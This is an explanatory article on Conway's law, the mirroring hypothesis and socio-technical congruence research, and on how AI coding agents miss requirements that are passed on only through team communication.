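# Organizational structure as an unwritten specification for AI agents that build software

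## Specifications, teams and coding agents

A software specification is the set of statements, in documents, tests or code contracts, about what a program must do. It helps the people who build, pay for and later change the program work towards the same behavior. No company writes everything down, so programmers also follow rules they learned by asking colleagues or from colleagues who reviewed their work and objected. Who asks whom depends a good deal on how the company divides its people into teams. Team structure can therefore help people work towards the same behavior, as a specification does, even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

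Software researchers have discussed the link between teams and code since the late 1960s, often in terms of Conway's law, the claim that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. The link matters more in practice now that AI systems write much of the new code. An AI system that takes over a programmer's task receives the written material that came with it, but does not automatically receive what the programmer would have heard from colleagues.

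### What a specification covers

Specifications come in several forms. A requirements document, usually long and written before the work starts, describes what a system is for and what its users must be able to do with it. A ticket, or issue in many tools, is a short entry in a shared list that describes one requested change, often in a single sentence. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Interfaces are the form closest to the code and follow from how programmers divide up a program.

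A module is a part of a program, either one file or a group of related files, that people can work on as a unit. Its interface is the set of operations it offers to other modules, including the inputs each operation takes and the results it returns. For example, the module that keeps a shop's accounts might offer an operation that takes an order number and an amount and records a refund. Programmers elsewhere in the company can use that operation without learning how the module works inside.

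Two parts of a system have a technical dependency when changing one may require changing the other. Many dependencies are easy to find because one file calls an operation in another by name. Others are harder to find because neither file mentions the other. For example, if the checkout stores prices in a database in cents and the sales report reads them as cents, switching the checkout to dollars makes the report wrong.

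Every form of specification leaves things out. A test covers only the inputs its author thought of. An interface defines only the format of a request, so the refund operation above will accept any amount, even one that someone should have approved first. The author of a ticket writes for a colleague and omits what a colleague already knows. Requirements documents are longer, but their authors write them before anyone proposes the next change, and many conditions matter only when a particular change affects them. Listing all such conditions in advance would take a lot of work, and the list would be mostly irrelevant to any given task and soon out of date.

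Code determines exactly what a program does, but reading it does not reveal which behavior the company needs and which is accidental. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe an order system with two states, active and cancelled. "Cancelled" covers both orders that customers called off and orders that the system closed because payment did not arrive in time. To add a separate "expired" state for the unpaid orders, which looks like a change of a few lines, somebody has to work out what happens if a payment arrives after the order expires, how the new state affects refunds already under way, and whether the old records hold enough information to tell the two kinds of closure apart. A careful reader of the code might be able to answer the question about old records. But the company has to decide how to handle late payments, and if nobody has done so, the code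 will not contain the answer.

An unwritten requirement is a condition that the organization would enforce on a change but that does not appear in any document, test or code available to whoever makes the change. A programmer's private taste does not count unless the organization would enforce it. A rule in the finance department's handbook counts as unwritten for a programmer who cannot open the handbook.

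### How coding agents work

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits the code in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. It also runs tools and tests and submits changes, all with little step-by-step direction. The agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model open files and run commands. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. It uses the output of each step in the next and can chain dozens of steps, and a person can interrupt at any point.

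The task reaches the agent as a typed request or a ticket. Written specifications matter more in this arrangement than they used to. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, points out that agents can derive plans, code and tests from a specification and check their results against it, and that tests now provide feedback throughout the work instead of only checking it at the end. An omission in the specification can therefore pass into the plan, the code and the tests.

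The agent's access to information beyond the task depends on the product and how its users have set it up. Claude Code can access the project's files, the recent history of changes and any command that its user could run. It also loads a context file, a text file of standing instructions for agents, and some notes saved from earlier work. According to Anthropic, each session otherwise starts without the earlier conversations. The cloud agent in Copilot, the AI product of the code-hosting company GitHub, has narrower access by default. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can draw only on the repository where it is working, including that repository's tickets and past changes. The repository's owners can connect further sources, and staff can call the agent into a discussion on Slack or Microsoft Teams, where colleagues can add background. An agent can therefore read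 some of a company's conversations if somebody arranges access, but not spoken remarks that nobody recorded.

When the agent finishes its work, it typically submits a pull request, a proposal to add its edits to the shared version of the code. Other people can comment on the proposal, approve it or reject it, and the edits become part of the product once someone merges it. Copilot's agent can run the project's automated tests in its own temporary environment before it opens a pull request. It opens exactly one pull request per task and cannot change two repositories in one run.

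The person who asked for the work is normally its first reviewer. On GitHub, the agent requests a review from whoever assigned it the ticket. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval does not count and another reviewer must approve. That reviewer may not be the person who knows what is missing.

The second reviewer can be an AI agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets an AI review count towards the required approvals. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596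 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories and found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no human looked at is probably lower.

Human reviewers are also short of time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gain turned into finished software.

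More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That made 110 million agent-started requests in one month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that this is a minimum, because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect, and that it counts proposals rather than lines of code. Rojas also reports that 87% of the agent-started requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. A change to more files is more likely to affect something another person maintains.

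The share of merged code written by AI varies widely between companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organizations put the share at about 30% on average for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic is an AI laboratory, not a typical software company, and the DX figure relies on developers' estimates of their own code.

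### What it means for a change to fit the organization

A code change is aligned with what the organization needs when the organization would accept it if everyone affected understood it. The definition includes understanding because most of the people a change affects never see the code and find out later, from an angry customer or a figure that does not add up. A change can meet this standard even if some people dislike it, as when a company knows its support team objects and decides to make the change anyway.

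Delivering what a company needs can differ from obeying the ticket. A programmer who adds an approval step that the ticket never mentioned has gone beyond the request and may have delivered what the company needed. It can also differ from passing the tests, since tests check only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Wang and Liu make a similar distinction between finishing a change and accepting it. They argue that finishing the code does not settle whether anyone has sufficiently decided the goal, whether the parts work together, or who can accept the risk that remains after release. Their framework is theoretical and has not yet been tested empirically, but this distinction does not depend on the rest of it.

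More capable agents only partly narrow the gap. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks had no clear specification, so an agent can evidently work out much that nobody spelled out. A second AI model judged the sessions, counting a success when the agent had clearly done the user's task without needing correction. This measures how well the agent served the user. If the user does not know about a requirement either, a session can count as a success even when it produces a change the company would have refused.

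### Ana, Ben and Chloe

A small invented case shows how this happens. Three programmers at an online shop look after four files.

| File | Owner | What the file does |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Ana | Takes the customer's order and payment |
| Refunds | Ana | Returns money to customers |
| Ledger | Ben | Records every movement of money |
| Support screen | Chloe | Shows the state of each order to the staff who answer customers |

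Owning a file here means being responsible for it and having the authority to accept the risk of changing it. The refunds file depends on the other three. It uses the payment details from checkout, records each repayment in the ledger, and sends the order's new state to the support screen.

A ticket reads "let customers cancel after payment". Ben knows that large refunds need approval from the finance department. Chloe knows that support staff must see a cancellation at once, or they will tell a customer that a cancelled order is on its way. Nobody has written either fact down. The ledger file accepts a refund of any size, and no test checks how quickly the support screen changes.

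Suppose Ana does the work herself. She has to change the refunds file, so she has a reason to talk to Ben and Chloe. Researchers measure how often people with such a reason actually coordinate, and call this socio-technical congruence. Ben might mention the finance rule when she asks him how the ledger handles a cancelled order. Chloe might see the change in review and ask when her screen will show it. But neither conversation is guaranteed. If Ana were in a hurry or Ben were on holiday, the shop would ship the same mistake even though no AI was involved.

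Now suppose Ana assigns the ticket to a coding agent. The agent reads the four files and their history, adds a cancel button to the checkout and connects it to the refunds file. It writes a test in which a customer pays, cancels and gets the money back, and the test passes. Ana reads the pull request and finds what she asked for. A second reviewer, who is neither Ben nor Chloe, approves it. The shop can now pay out a refund of several thousand dollars without anyone in finance knowing, and its support staff may be looking at an order that no longer exists. The agent followed the ticket, and both reviewers followed the procedure. How could what Ben and Chloe know have reached the agent, or anyone who could stop the change, before it merged?

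## Conway's law and the evidence for mirroring

At the shop, Ana's work on refunds gives her a reason to talk to Ben and to Chloe, who have no such reason to talk to each other. According to Conway's law, conversations and dependencies normally match like this because the designers' conversations shape the design.

Melvin Conway, a computer scientist, submitted an article describing the idea to the *Harvard Business Review* in 1967. By his own account, the journal rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Fred Brooks later named the law after Conway in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects. The journal's objection was reasonable, since the article offers an argument and some anecdotes but no measurements.

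### Conway's argument

Conway (1968) argues in *How Do Committees Invent?* that forming the groups that will design a system already settles part of the design, perhaps without anyone noticing. Whoever is in charge needs a rough idea of the system's parts to decide which groups to set up. Each group then designs its own part, the groups coordinate where their parts meet, and somebody combines the results. A company that sets up a payments team and a customer service team has more or less decided that payments and customer service will be separate parts of the software. Forming the groups also rules out, in practice, any design that needs constant cooperation between people who have no way to communicate.

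The article centers on an argument that Conway calls a "proof", in quotation marks. He represents the system as a set of points, one for each part, with a line between any two parts that work together. Each part has a group that designed it. If a line joins two parts, their groups must have agreed on an interface; otherwise, the groups had nothing to agree on. A drawing of the groups, with a line between any two that negotiated, will therefore have the same pattern of lines as the drawing of the system.

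The two drawings may have different numbers of points, because one group can design several parts, which then merge into a single point. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves connections a homomorphism, even if it merges points. The shop's four files reduce to three people: checkout and refunds merge into Ana, and lines run from her to Ben and to Chloe. Later writers sometimes state the law more strictly than Conway did. *Beyond the Shades of Conway's Law* (De Pauw, 2026) quotes a 1979 textbook by Yourdon and Constantine in which the two structures are "isomorphic", which in mathematics means that they match one to one. Taken literally, that would rule out one person owning two files, as Ana does.

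The weak step in the proof is the inference that if two parts work together, the people who designed them must have negotiated. Conway concedes in a note that this claim may be trivial, depending on what negotiation means. If using an interface that a colleague published counts as negotiating with her, the law is true by definition and doesn't show who talks to whom. If only real discussion counts, the law can be false, since a programmer can use an operation whose author left the company years ago. There can also be dependencies nobody knows about, like the sales report that reads prices in cents. In their research review *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) read Conway's argument as covering only dependencies that work, and add that hidden ones may remain and cause the system to break down.

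Conway also makes an argument that does not rely on the proof. Many designs can meet the same requirements, and groups that find it hard to talk to each other will tend to choose one in which their parts have little to do with each other. He expects the effect to be stronger in large organizations, because the number of possible pairs of people grows much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Managers have to restrict communication so that people can get any work done, and if they restrict it to the chain of command, the design comes to resemble the organization chart.

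In one of the article's examples, a research contractor had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programming language into instructions a computer can run. The contractor put five people on the compiler for the language COBOL and three on the one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. The example is weak evidence because the contractor chose the team sizes after estimating how hard each job would be, so a harder job could explain both the larger team and the extra phases.

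### Thompson's claim that tasks shape organizations

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson, a professor of sociology and business administration at Indiana University, described the opposite causal direction from Conway's law, with dependencies in the work shaping the organization. Thompson held that rational organizations group jobs to keep coordination costs low, according to the list of the book's claims in Nickols's *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (2019). They first group people whose work is reciprocally interdependent, meaning that each needs what the other produces, and give these local groups some autonomy. Next they group people who hand work on in sequence. They group people by type of job only where neither kind of dependence exists. If reciprocal dependence crosses the boundary between two groups, they join those groups into a larger one.

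Thompson therefore expects the organization to adapt to the task, whereas Conway expects the design to adapt to the organization. Colfer and Baldwin found no evidence that the two men knew of each other. The direction matters when deciding what to change. Suppose the refunds and ledger files are so entangled that changing one always requires changing the other. On Thompson's view, the shop should put Ana and Ben on the same team. On Conway's view, the files may have become entangled because Ana and Ben already sat side by side and could sort out any problem in a minute, and moving them apart might in time produce a cleaner division.

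Both effects can operate in the same company. Colfer and Baldwin observe that management scholars tend to treat the technology as fixed, while engineers tend to treat the organization as fixed, although people can change either with some effort. If the two match when researchers study a company at a single point in time, they can't tell from that which came first. Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance*, cite the computer scientist David Parnas, who defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Where modules are defined this way, dividing the code and dividing the work are one decision, so neither comes first.

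### The mirroring hypothesis in two matrices

Colfer and Baldwin's mirroring hypothesis is that the network of technical dependencies in a complex system corresponds to the network of organizational ties among the people who work on it. The hypothesis does not specify which causes the other. An organizational tie is a link that helps people coordinate. Conway and Thompson mainly had communication in mind, but conversations are hard to observe, so researchers often record whether people share a location or an employer instead.

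In their example, Alice does task 1, Bob does task 2 and Carol does task 3. Task 2 depends on task 1, and there are no other dependencies. Each row of the technical matrix shows what one task depends on.

| Technical dependencies | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | – | | |
| Task 2 | x | – | |
| Task 3 | | | – |

The organizational matrix has people in place of tasks and a mark for each pair who share a tie.

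| Organizational ties | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | – | | |
| Bob | x | – | |
| Carol | | | – |

Mirroring is perfect here because the same cell is marked in both matrices. If Bob talked to Carol instead of Alice, each matrix would still have one mark, but in different cells, and the hypothesis would fail. A test of mirroring in this sense has to compare the positions of the marks as well as their number.

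Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to conserve attention. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a large project, so it makes sense to connect only the people whose work is likely to conflict. These links can form without a plan, because people who keep running into the same problem start to talk to each other, and they keep talking if the problem persists.

The hypothesis has a descriptive and a normative version. The descriptive version is that organizational ties are more likely to exist where there are technical dependencies and likely to be absent where there are none. Testing it requires data on dependencies and separate data on ties. The normative version is that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones perform badly, so testing it also requires a measure of performance. The descriptive version could be true of every company even if the normative version were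 false.

### Matched products and propagation cost

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested whether very different organizations design the same kind of software differently, as they should if organizations shape designs. They compared commercial firms, where a small team works full time in one place under a manager, with open-source communities, which publish their code for anyone to use and change. Contributors to these communities are largely volunteers with different employers and aims, and nobody has formal authority over them. For example, the credits for GnuCash, an open-source personal finance program, list 138 contributors who, judging by their email addresses, come from 76 organizations and 27 countries. The researchers predicted that these loosely connected groups would write more modular code, in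 which a change to one part is less likely to affect the others.

To measure modularity, MacCormack and colleagues built a dependency matrix for each product, with the product's source files as both rows and columns. They used a software tool to find function calls between files. If file 1 calls a function in file 2, then file 1 depends on file 2, and the matrix has a mark in row 1, column 2.

A change can also spread through a chain of files, so the researchers counted indirect dependencies too. Their worked example has six elements. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F. That makes five direct dependencies. There are three chains of two steps, from A to D, from A to E and from C to F, and one chain of three steps, from A to F. Each element also counts as depending on itself, which adds six. The full matrix has a filled cell for each of these dependencies,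 labeled here by its kind:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | self | direct | direct | two steps | two steps | three steps |
| B | | self | | direct | | |
| C | | | self | | direct | two steps |
| D | | | | self | | |
| E | | | | | self | direct |
| F | | | | | | self |

If M is the matrix of direct dependencies, M² shows the chains of two steps and M³ the chains of three. The full matrix is the sum of these powers, starting with M⁰, which represents each element's dependence on itself.

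The propagation cost is the share of cells that are filled, here 15 of 36, or 41.7%. It gives the average share of the system that a change to one randomly chosen element could affect. The filled cells in each column mark the elements that a change to that column's element could reach. A change to F could reach four elements (F, E, C and A), while a change to A could reach only A. The average over all six columns is 2.5 elements out of six, or 41.7%.

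The propagation cost depends on how the dependencies are arranged as well as how many there are. If the same five dependencies formed a single chain from A to F, 21 cells would be filled and the cost would rise to 58.3%. If A depended directly on each of the other five, and those five depended on nothing, the cost would fall to 30.6%.

MacCormack and colleagues compared five types of product, with two comparisons for operating systems:

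| Type of product | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Tightly organized team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial software | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
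| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The community's product had the lower propagation cost in every comparison, by a factor of between two and six. The number of function calls alone does not explain the difference. Gnumeric had slightly more direct dependencies for its size than StarCalc, but less than half the propagation cost, because its dependencies formed fewer long chains.

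The sample covers only five types of product, because few open-source projects had the 300 or more source files the researchers looked for and firms rarely let outsiders see their code. If the kind of organization made no difference, the open-source product would be more modular in all five comparisons about one time in 32, so MacCormack and colleagues treat the result as statistically significant. But the calculation assumes the five results are independent, and StarWriter and StarCalc came from the same German firm's office suite.

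Because of that secrecy, the researchers also had to use substitutes. MyBooks is the only conventional closed product on the commercial side. StarWriter, StarCalc, Solaris and XNU began inside firms that later published the code, so the researchers used the first published version as a substitute for the firm's own design. This seems reasonable, although XNU also includes a component from Carnegie Mellon University. Berkeley DB had an open-source license, but the researchers counted it as tightly organized because it was written by a handful of developers who worked closely together. I don't object to that choice, since the prediction concerns how people work together, not which license they use.

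The evidence about the commercial teams is weaker. MacCormack and colleagues had no contributor counts for them and relied on press reports, encyclopedia entries and what one company's developer told them. They also matched products by type and size without checking that each pair had the same features. Solaris has almost twice as many files as the version of Linux it was paired with, so they added XNU, a much closer match in size.

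Gnumeric's propagation cost is two to three times that of most of the other open-source products. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to its code, and four people about 70%. In the open-source Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1%, the top four had made less than 25%. Gnumeric's developers were thus closer to a small team than to a scattered community, which fits the prediction. However, the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result. They also mention that the cause could run the other way, since code this entangled may have discouraged new contributors.

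The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. Conway's mechanism is that colleagues in one office can easily use each other's work in progress, so their modules grow together, while volunteers who never meet make fewer connections. But the founder of an open-source project may also choose a modular design because volunteers cannot contribute to a program they have to understand as a whole. And if volunteers join only projects that are easy to work on, a sample of successful projects will contain mostly modular ones, whatever the effect of organization on design. MacCormack and colleagues discuss all of these possibilities and suspect that several operate together. Their data show a strong link between the kind of organization and the kind of design, but cannot separate the causes.

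### The review of 142 studies

Colfer and Baldwin looked at how often other researchers had found mirroring. They searched 19 journals and an index of computing literature in 2009, followed up references, and added newer work in 2015. Of the 142 studies they collected, 68 were descriptive and 74 normative. Software was the most common subject, with 39 studies, and the others covered cars, semiconductors, aircraft, construction and more. The descriptive studies came out as follows:

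| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within firms | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All industry and firm studies | 50 | 35 | 11 | 4 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Of the 50 studies of industries and firms, 70% strongly supported the mirroring hypothesis, 22% partially supported it and 8% did not support it. Of the 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of them open-source software, 56% did not support it.

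The 70% combines different kinds of findings. In the industry studies, a product became more modular and the industry then broke up into specialized firms. In most of the supportive studies of buyers and suppliers, firms were more likely to buy a component from outside if it was modular, which is evidence about who shares an employer, not about who talks to whom. The studies within firms are closest to Ana, Ben and Chloe's situation, and 12 of those 16 found that communication followed dependencies. One study in the review, by Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), examined the development of a jet engine. As MacCormack and colleagues summarize it, the engineers' communication mostly followed the important interfaces, but mismatches were more likely where a dependency crossed a boundary between groups or between parts of the engine.

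Mirroring may also be less consistent among software firms than the total suggests. Three of the four industry and firm studies that found no mirroring were about software, although Colfer and Baldwin note that most of the software firms in their sample were mirrored. They describe their classification as subjective and coarse, and a count of studies gives a small case study the same weight as a large survey. The figures support the view that mirroring is common in firms, but they do not give the probability that a particular software company is mirrored.

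### Why open source counts for and against mirroring

The matched products are evidence for mirroring because the open-source code was more modular, yet open-source projects are the main evidence against mirroring in the review. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. MacCormack and colleagues compared the technical matrices of two products to see which had more filled cells. They did not record which contributors talked to each other. To test whether a single project is mirrored, a researcher has to check whether the same cells are filled in its technical and organizational matrices.

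A project can easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, a community's program might have twenty parts with few dependencies between them. Two experienced programmers work on all twenty, and the other contributors send in small corrections and never write to each other. The code is modular, as one would expect from a loose community. But the contributors are not divided by module, and two people whose corrections affect each other may have no tie.

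The details of the review fit this explanation. Colfer and Baldwin count five open-source studies in favor of mirroring. Four of them found that the code was modular and relatively easy to understand, and only one found that communication followed dependencies. They count ten open-source studies against mirroring. Four of these described core developers who contributed to many modules, one was a study they considered flawed, and five described temporary groups that worked closely together for short periods. In the FreeBSD operating system project, for instance, developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day.

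Whether the temporary groups are counterexamples depends on the definition of a tie. Colfer and Baldwin say these groups hardly contradict the hypothesis, because their members communicated intensively while the work lasted. If those five studies were not counted as negative, the share of open-source studies that did not support mirroring would fall from 56% to 28%. People who coordinate without talking are stronger exceptions. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this coordination to digital tools that let contributors see and change each other's work directly.

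### Mirroring, requirements and performance

Even perfect mirroring would not show that team structure carries requirements. Suppose Ana shares an office with Ben and Chloe and talks to both of them every day. The organizational matrix would have a mark wherever the technical matrix has one, but neither matrix records what anyone said. The two would match even if Ana and Ben discussed only the format of ledger entries and never mentioned that finance has to approve large refunds.

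The people who set a requirement may not appear in the matrices. The finance department and the support staff who answer customers own no files, so a matrix based on code has no rows for them. A matrix based on function calls would also miss the dependency between the checkout and the sales report. Mirroring is evidence that programmers often have a link to the colleagues whose code theirs depends on. Separate evidence is needed to show that they use this link to pass on the conditions a change has to meet.

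Nor does the frequency of mirroring show that it is a good idea. A low propagation cost makes software easier to change, but MacCormack and colleagues point out that a firm may care more about speed or features. The normative studies address performance directly, and their results are mixed. In the 64 that concerned industries and firms, Colfer and Baldwin found 21 cases where mirrored organizations did well and 10 where unmirrored ones did badly, all of which supports the hypothesis. They also found 13 cases where unmirrored organizations did well and 6 where mirrored ones did badly, in most of which the firm's structure had kept it from seeing or using a new kind of design. (A few studies reported more than one result.)

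Another 20 cases involved partial mirroring, in which a firm maintains knowledge beyond its own tasks. All 20 did well, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect that this reflects researchers' preference for studying successful firms. The 10 unmirrored failures are more informative. These firms had divided their work to fit a design that was supposed to be modular, then ran into dependencies nobody had known about. The people who needed to solve those problems together had no established way to do so.

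In one of Conway's examples, two military services were ordered to develop a common weapon system and, after great effort, "produced a copy of their organization chart". Conway did not recommend such copying. He advised organizing a design effort around the need for communication and keeping the organization flexible, because the first design is almost never the best one. A company that builds its current team structure into its software may preserve a division of work it chose before it understood the problem.

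## Measuring whether the right people coordinate

Mirroring compares a whole system with a whole organization, which is too coarse to show whether Ana talked to the people she needed to for one change to refunds. Socio-technical congruence can be measured for a single change, file or release. Researchers list every pair of people who need to coordinate because they work on parts that depend on each other, then calculate the share of those pairs who did. Each pair on the list is a coordination requirement, and a listed pair who did not coordinate is a coordination gap. Researchers can then check whether work with fewer gaps turns out better.

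### Calculating congruence by hand

*Identification of Coordination Requirements* (Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues, 2006) describes how to work out who must coordinate with whom from records that a software company already keeps. The calculation needs a matrix A of who works on which files and a matrix D of which files depend on each other. For the shop, A has a 1 wherever a person looks after a file.

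| A | Checkout | Refunds | Ledger | Support screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The refunds file depends on the other three. People at both ends of a dependency may need to talk, so D has a 1 in both directions.

| D | Checkout | Refunds | Ledger | Support screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
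| Ledger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Support screen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Wagstrom and Herbsleb (2008), in *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, write the matrix of coordination requirements as

CR = A × D × Aᵀ

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying A by D gives, for each person, the number of links between that person's files and every file in the system. Ana's row becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, because checkout has a link to refunds, and refunds has links to the other three. Ben's row and Chloe's row are both 0, 1, 0, 0. Multiplying by Aᵀ then adds up the links according to who looks after the file at the other end.

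| CR | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2 counts the link between Ana's two files once from each end. Ana does not need to coordinate with herself, so the diagonal is excluded. The four remaining filled cells represent two pairs: Ana and Ben, and Ana and Chloe.

The observed coordination goes into another matrix of people by people, CA. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the cancellation ticket and nobody else does. CA then has two filled cells, one for Ana with Ben and one for Ben with Ana, and

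congruence = (cells filled in both CR and CA) ÷ (cells filled in CR) = 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2

The coordination gap is between Ana and Chloe. Wagstrom and Herbsleb also score each person separately, using only the pairs that include that person. Ana scores 1/2, Ben 1 and Chloe 0.

The formula ignores communication that no dependency requires. If Ben and Chloe talked every day, congruence would still be 1/2. As with mirroring, the content of a conversation makes no difference, so a message from Ana to Chloe about lunch would raise the score to 1 if the researcher counted every message. The score is undefined when nobody's files depend on anybody else's, because the calculation would divide by zero.

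### Two commercial projects

The most detailed evidence for congruence comes from *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013), which studied two companies that both wrote large systems but differed in nearly every other respect.

| | Storage project | Car project |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Distributed data storage system | Embedded software for cars |
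| Period | 39 months, four releases | 65 months |
| Developers | 114 in 8 teams | 380 in 37 teams |
| Locations | 3, in North America | 8, in Europe and India |
| Code | About 5 million lines | About 7 million lines |
| Completed modification requests | 8,257 | 4,170 |

A modification request, like a ticket, records one unit of work, such as a repair or a new feature. Both companies linked each request to the edits made for it, so the researchers could tell who had changed which files and why. The storage company was young and its product was new, while the car company had a mature product and well-defined procedures.

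Cataldo and Herbsleb measured coordination in several ways and calculated a separate congruence score for each. In both projects, they counted two people as coordinating if they belonged to the same team, and separately if they worked at the same location. These two measures show only that people could easily have talked, not that they did. The storage project also had records of actual exchanges, so there they counted a pair as coordinating if both had commented on the same request, or if they had discussed it in the company's chat channels. Three people who did not know the research questions read the chat logs to decide who had talked about what. All three read the logs for the same tenth of the requests, and the networks they drew for those requests matched 98.2% of the time.

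The researchers first measured how many days each request took, counting only the time when a developer was working on it. Requests with higher congruence finished sooner in both projects, by every available measure of coordination. Cataldo and Herbsleb had already published the storage results in 2008 with Kathleen Carley, after reporting a similar link in the 2006 paper, and the car project served as a replication.

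Each congruence score had a small effect compared with the developers' experience and with spreading the work over several locations. Adding the team and location scores improved the model's adjusted R², a measure of how much of the variation in times the model explains, by 6% for the storage project and 14% for the car project. Together, the congruence scores were the second most important factor in reducing the time requests took in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind the various kinds of experience.

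To measure failures, the researchers checked whether a file was later edited to fix a defect found in the field. Defects in finished cars are rare because they can lead to a recall, so for the automotive project they used defects found during integration and system testing. They assigned each file the median congruence of the requests that had involved editing it. Their model also accounted for the file's length, the size of past edits and several measures of its dependencies.

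In the storage project, same-team congruence ranged from 0.156 to 0.421. Moving a typical file from the bottom of that range to the top lowered its estimated probability of failure by 18.6%. In the car project, the range was much wider, from 0.009 to 0.891, but the same move lowered the probability by only 7.6%. These are relative reductions, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 41% in the storage project and 46% in the car project. Comments and chat were also associated with fewer failures in the storage project. Same-location congruence had a significant effect in the car project, but not in the storage project when the model included only team and location.

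A purely technical measure mattered more than congruence. A file was much less likely to fail when the files that depend on it also depend on each other. Between the lowest and highest values of this clustering, the estimated probability of failure fell by 71.6% in the storage project and 90.4% in the car project. Congruence therefore seems to be a real but modest predictor of quality in these companies. The gain from congruence was larger at the young company than at the one with mature procedures, as one would expect if procedures partly substitute for conversation.

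### Files that change together

A researcher can build matrix D from the text of the code by recording which files call operations or use data in other files. Cataldo and his colleagues also used the history of changes. They counted how often two files had changed as part of the same request and treated this as a logical dependency. In their 2008 study, logical dependencies predicted coordination needs significantly better than call and data dependencies did.

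The researchers suggest that change history captures relationships in meaning that the code's text does not show. An analysis of calls misses the dependency between the shop's checkout and its sales report, but the history would show it if a past change to the price format had forced someone to edit both files. Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues (2009), in *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures*, found the same ranking for defects that customers reported. They used data from two companies, covering 154 developers and eight years of work in total, to compare dependencies in the code's text, logical dependencies and dependencies between people's work. All three were associated with more defects, and logical dependencies explained most of the variation.

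History has weaknesses too. Some files change together for trivial reasons, such as a new copyright date, so Wagstrom and Herbsleb discarded any operation on more than 20 files because such changes had little to do with technical work. Missing entries are harder to deal with. If nobody has ever had to change refunds and the support screen together, D has a zero there, and the calculation does not list Ana and Chloe as a pair. The cancellation ticket may be the first change that connects the two files. Files also appear together in the history only if somebody already knew to change both. If an earlier programmer had forgotten the support screen, there would have been a bug but no record of the dependency, at least until somebody fixed it.

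### Requirements that keep moving

The 2006 paper reported that coordination requirements were highly volatile and often crossed team boundaries. Cataldo and Herbsleb later measured the volatility. In an average month, each engineer in the storage project needed to coordinate with about 27 people, and about three of those requirements had not existed the month before. In the car project, about five of 26 were new. During a few months, new requirements made up more than 30% of the total. In the storage project, these peaks coincided with work on core features, when a typical task involved about three components of the system instead of fewer than two. The researchers found no such explanation in the car project.

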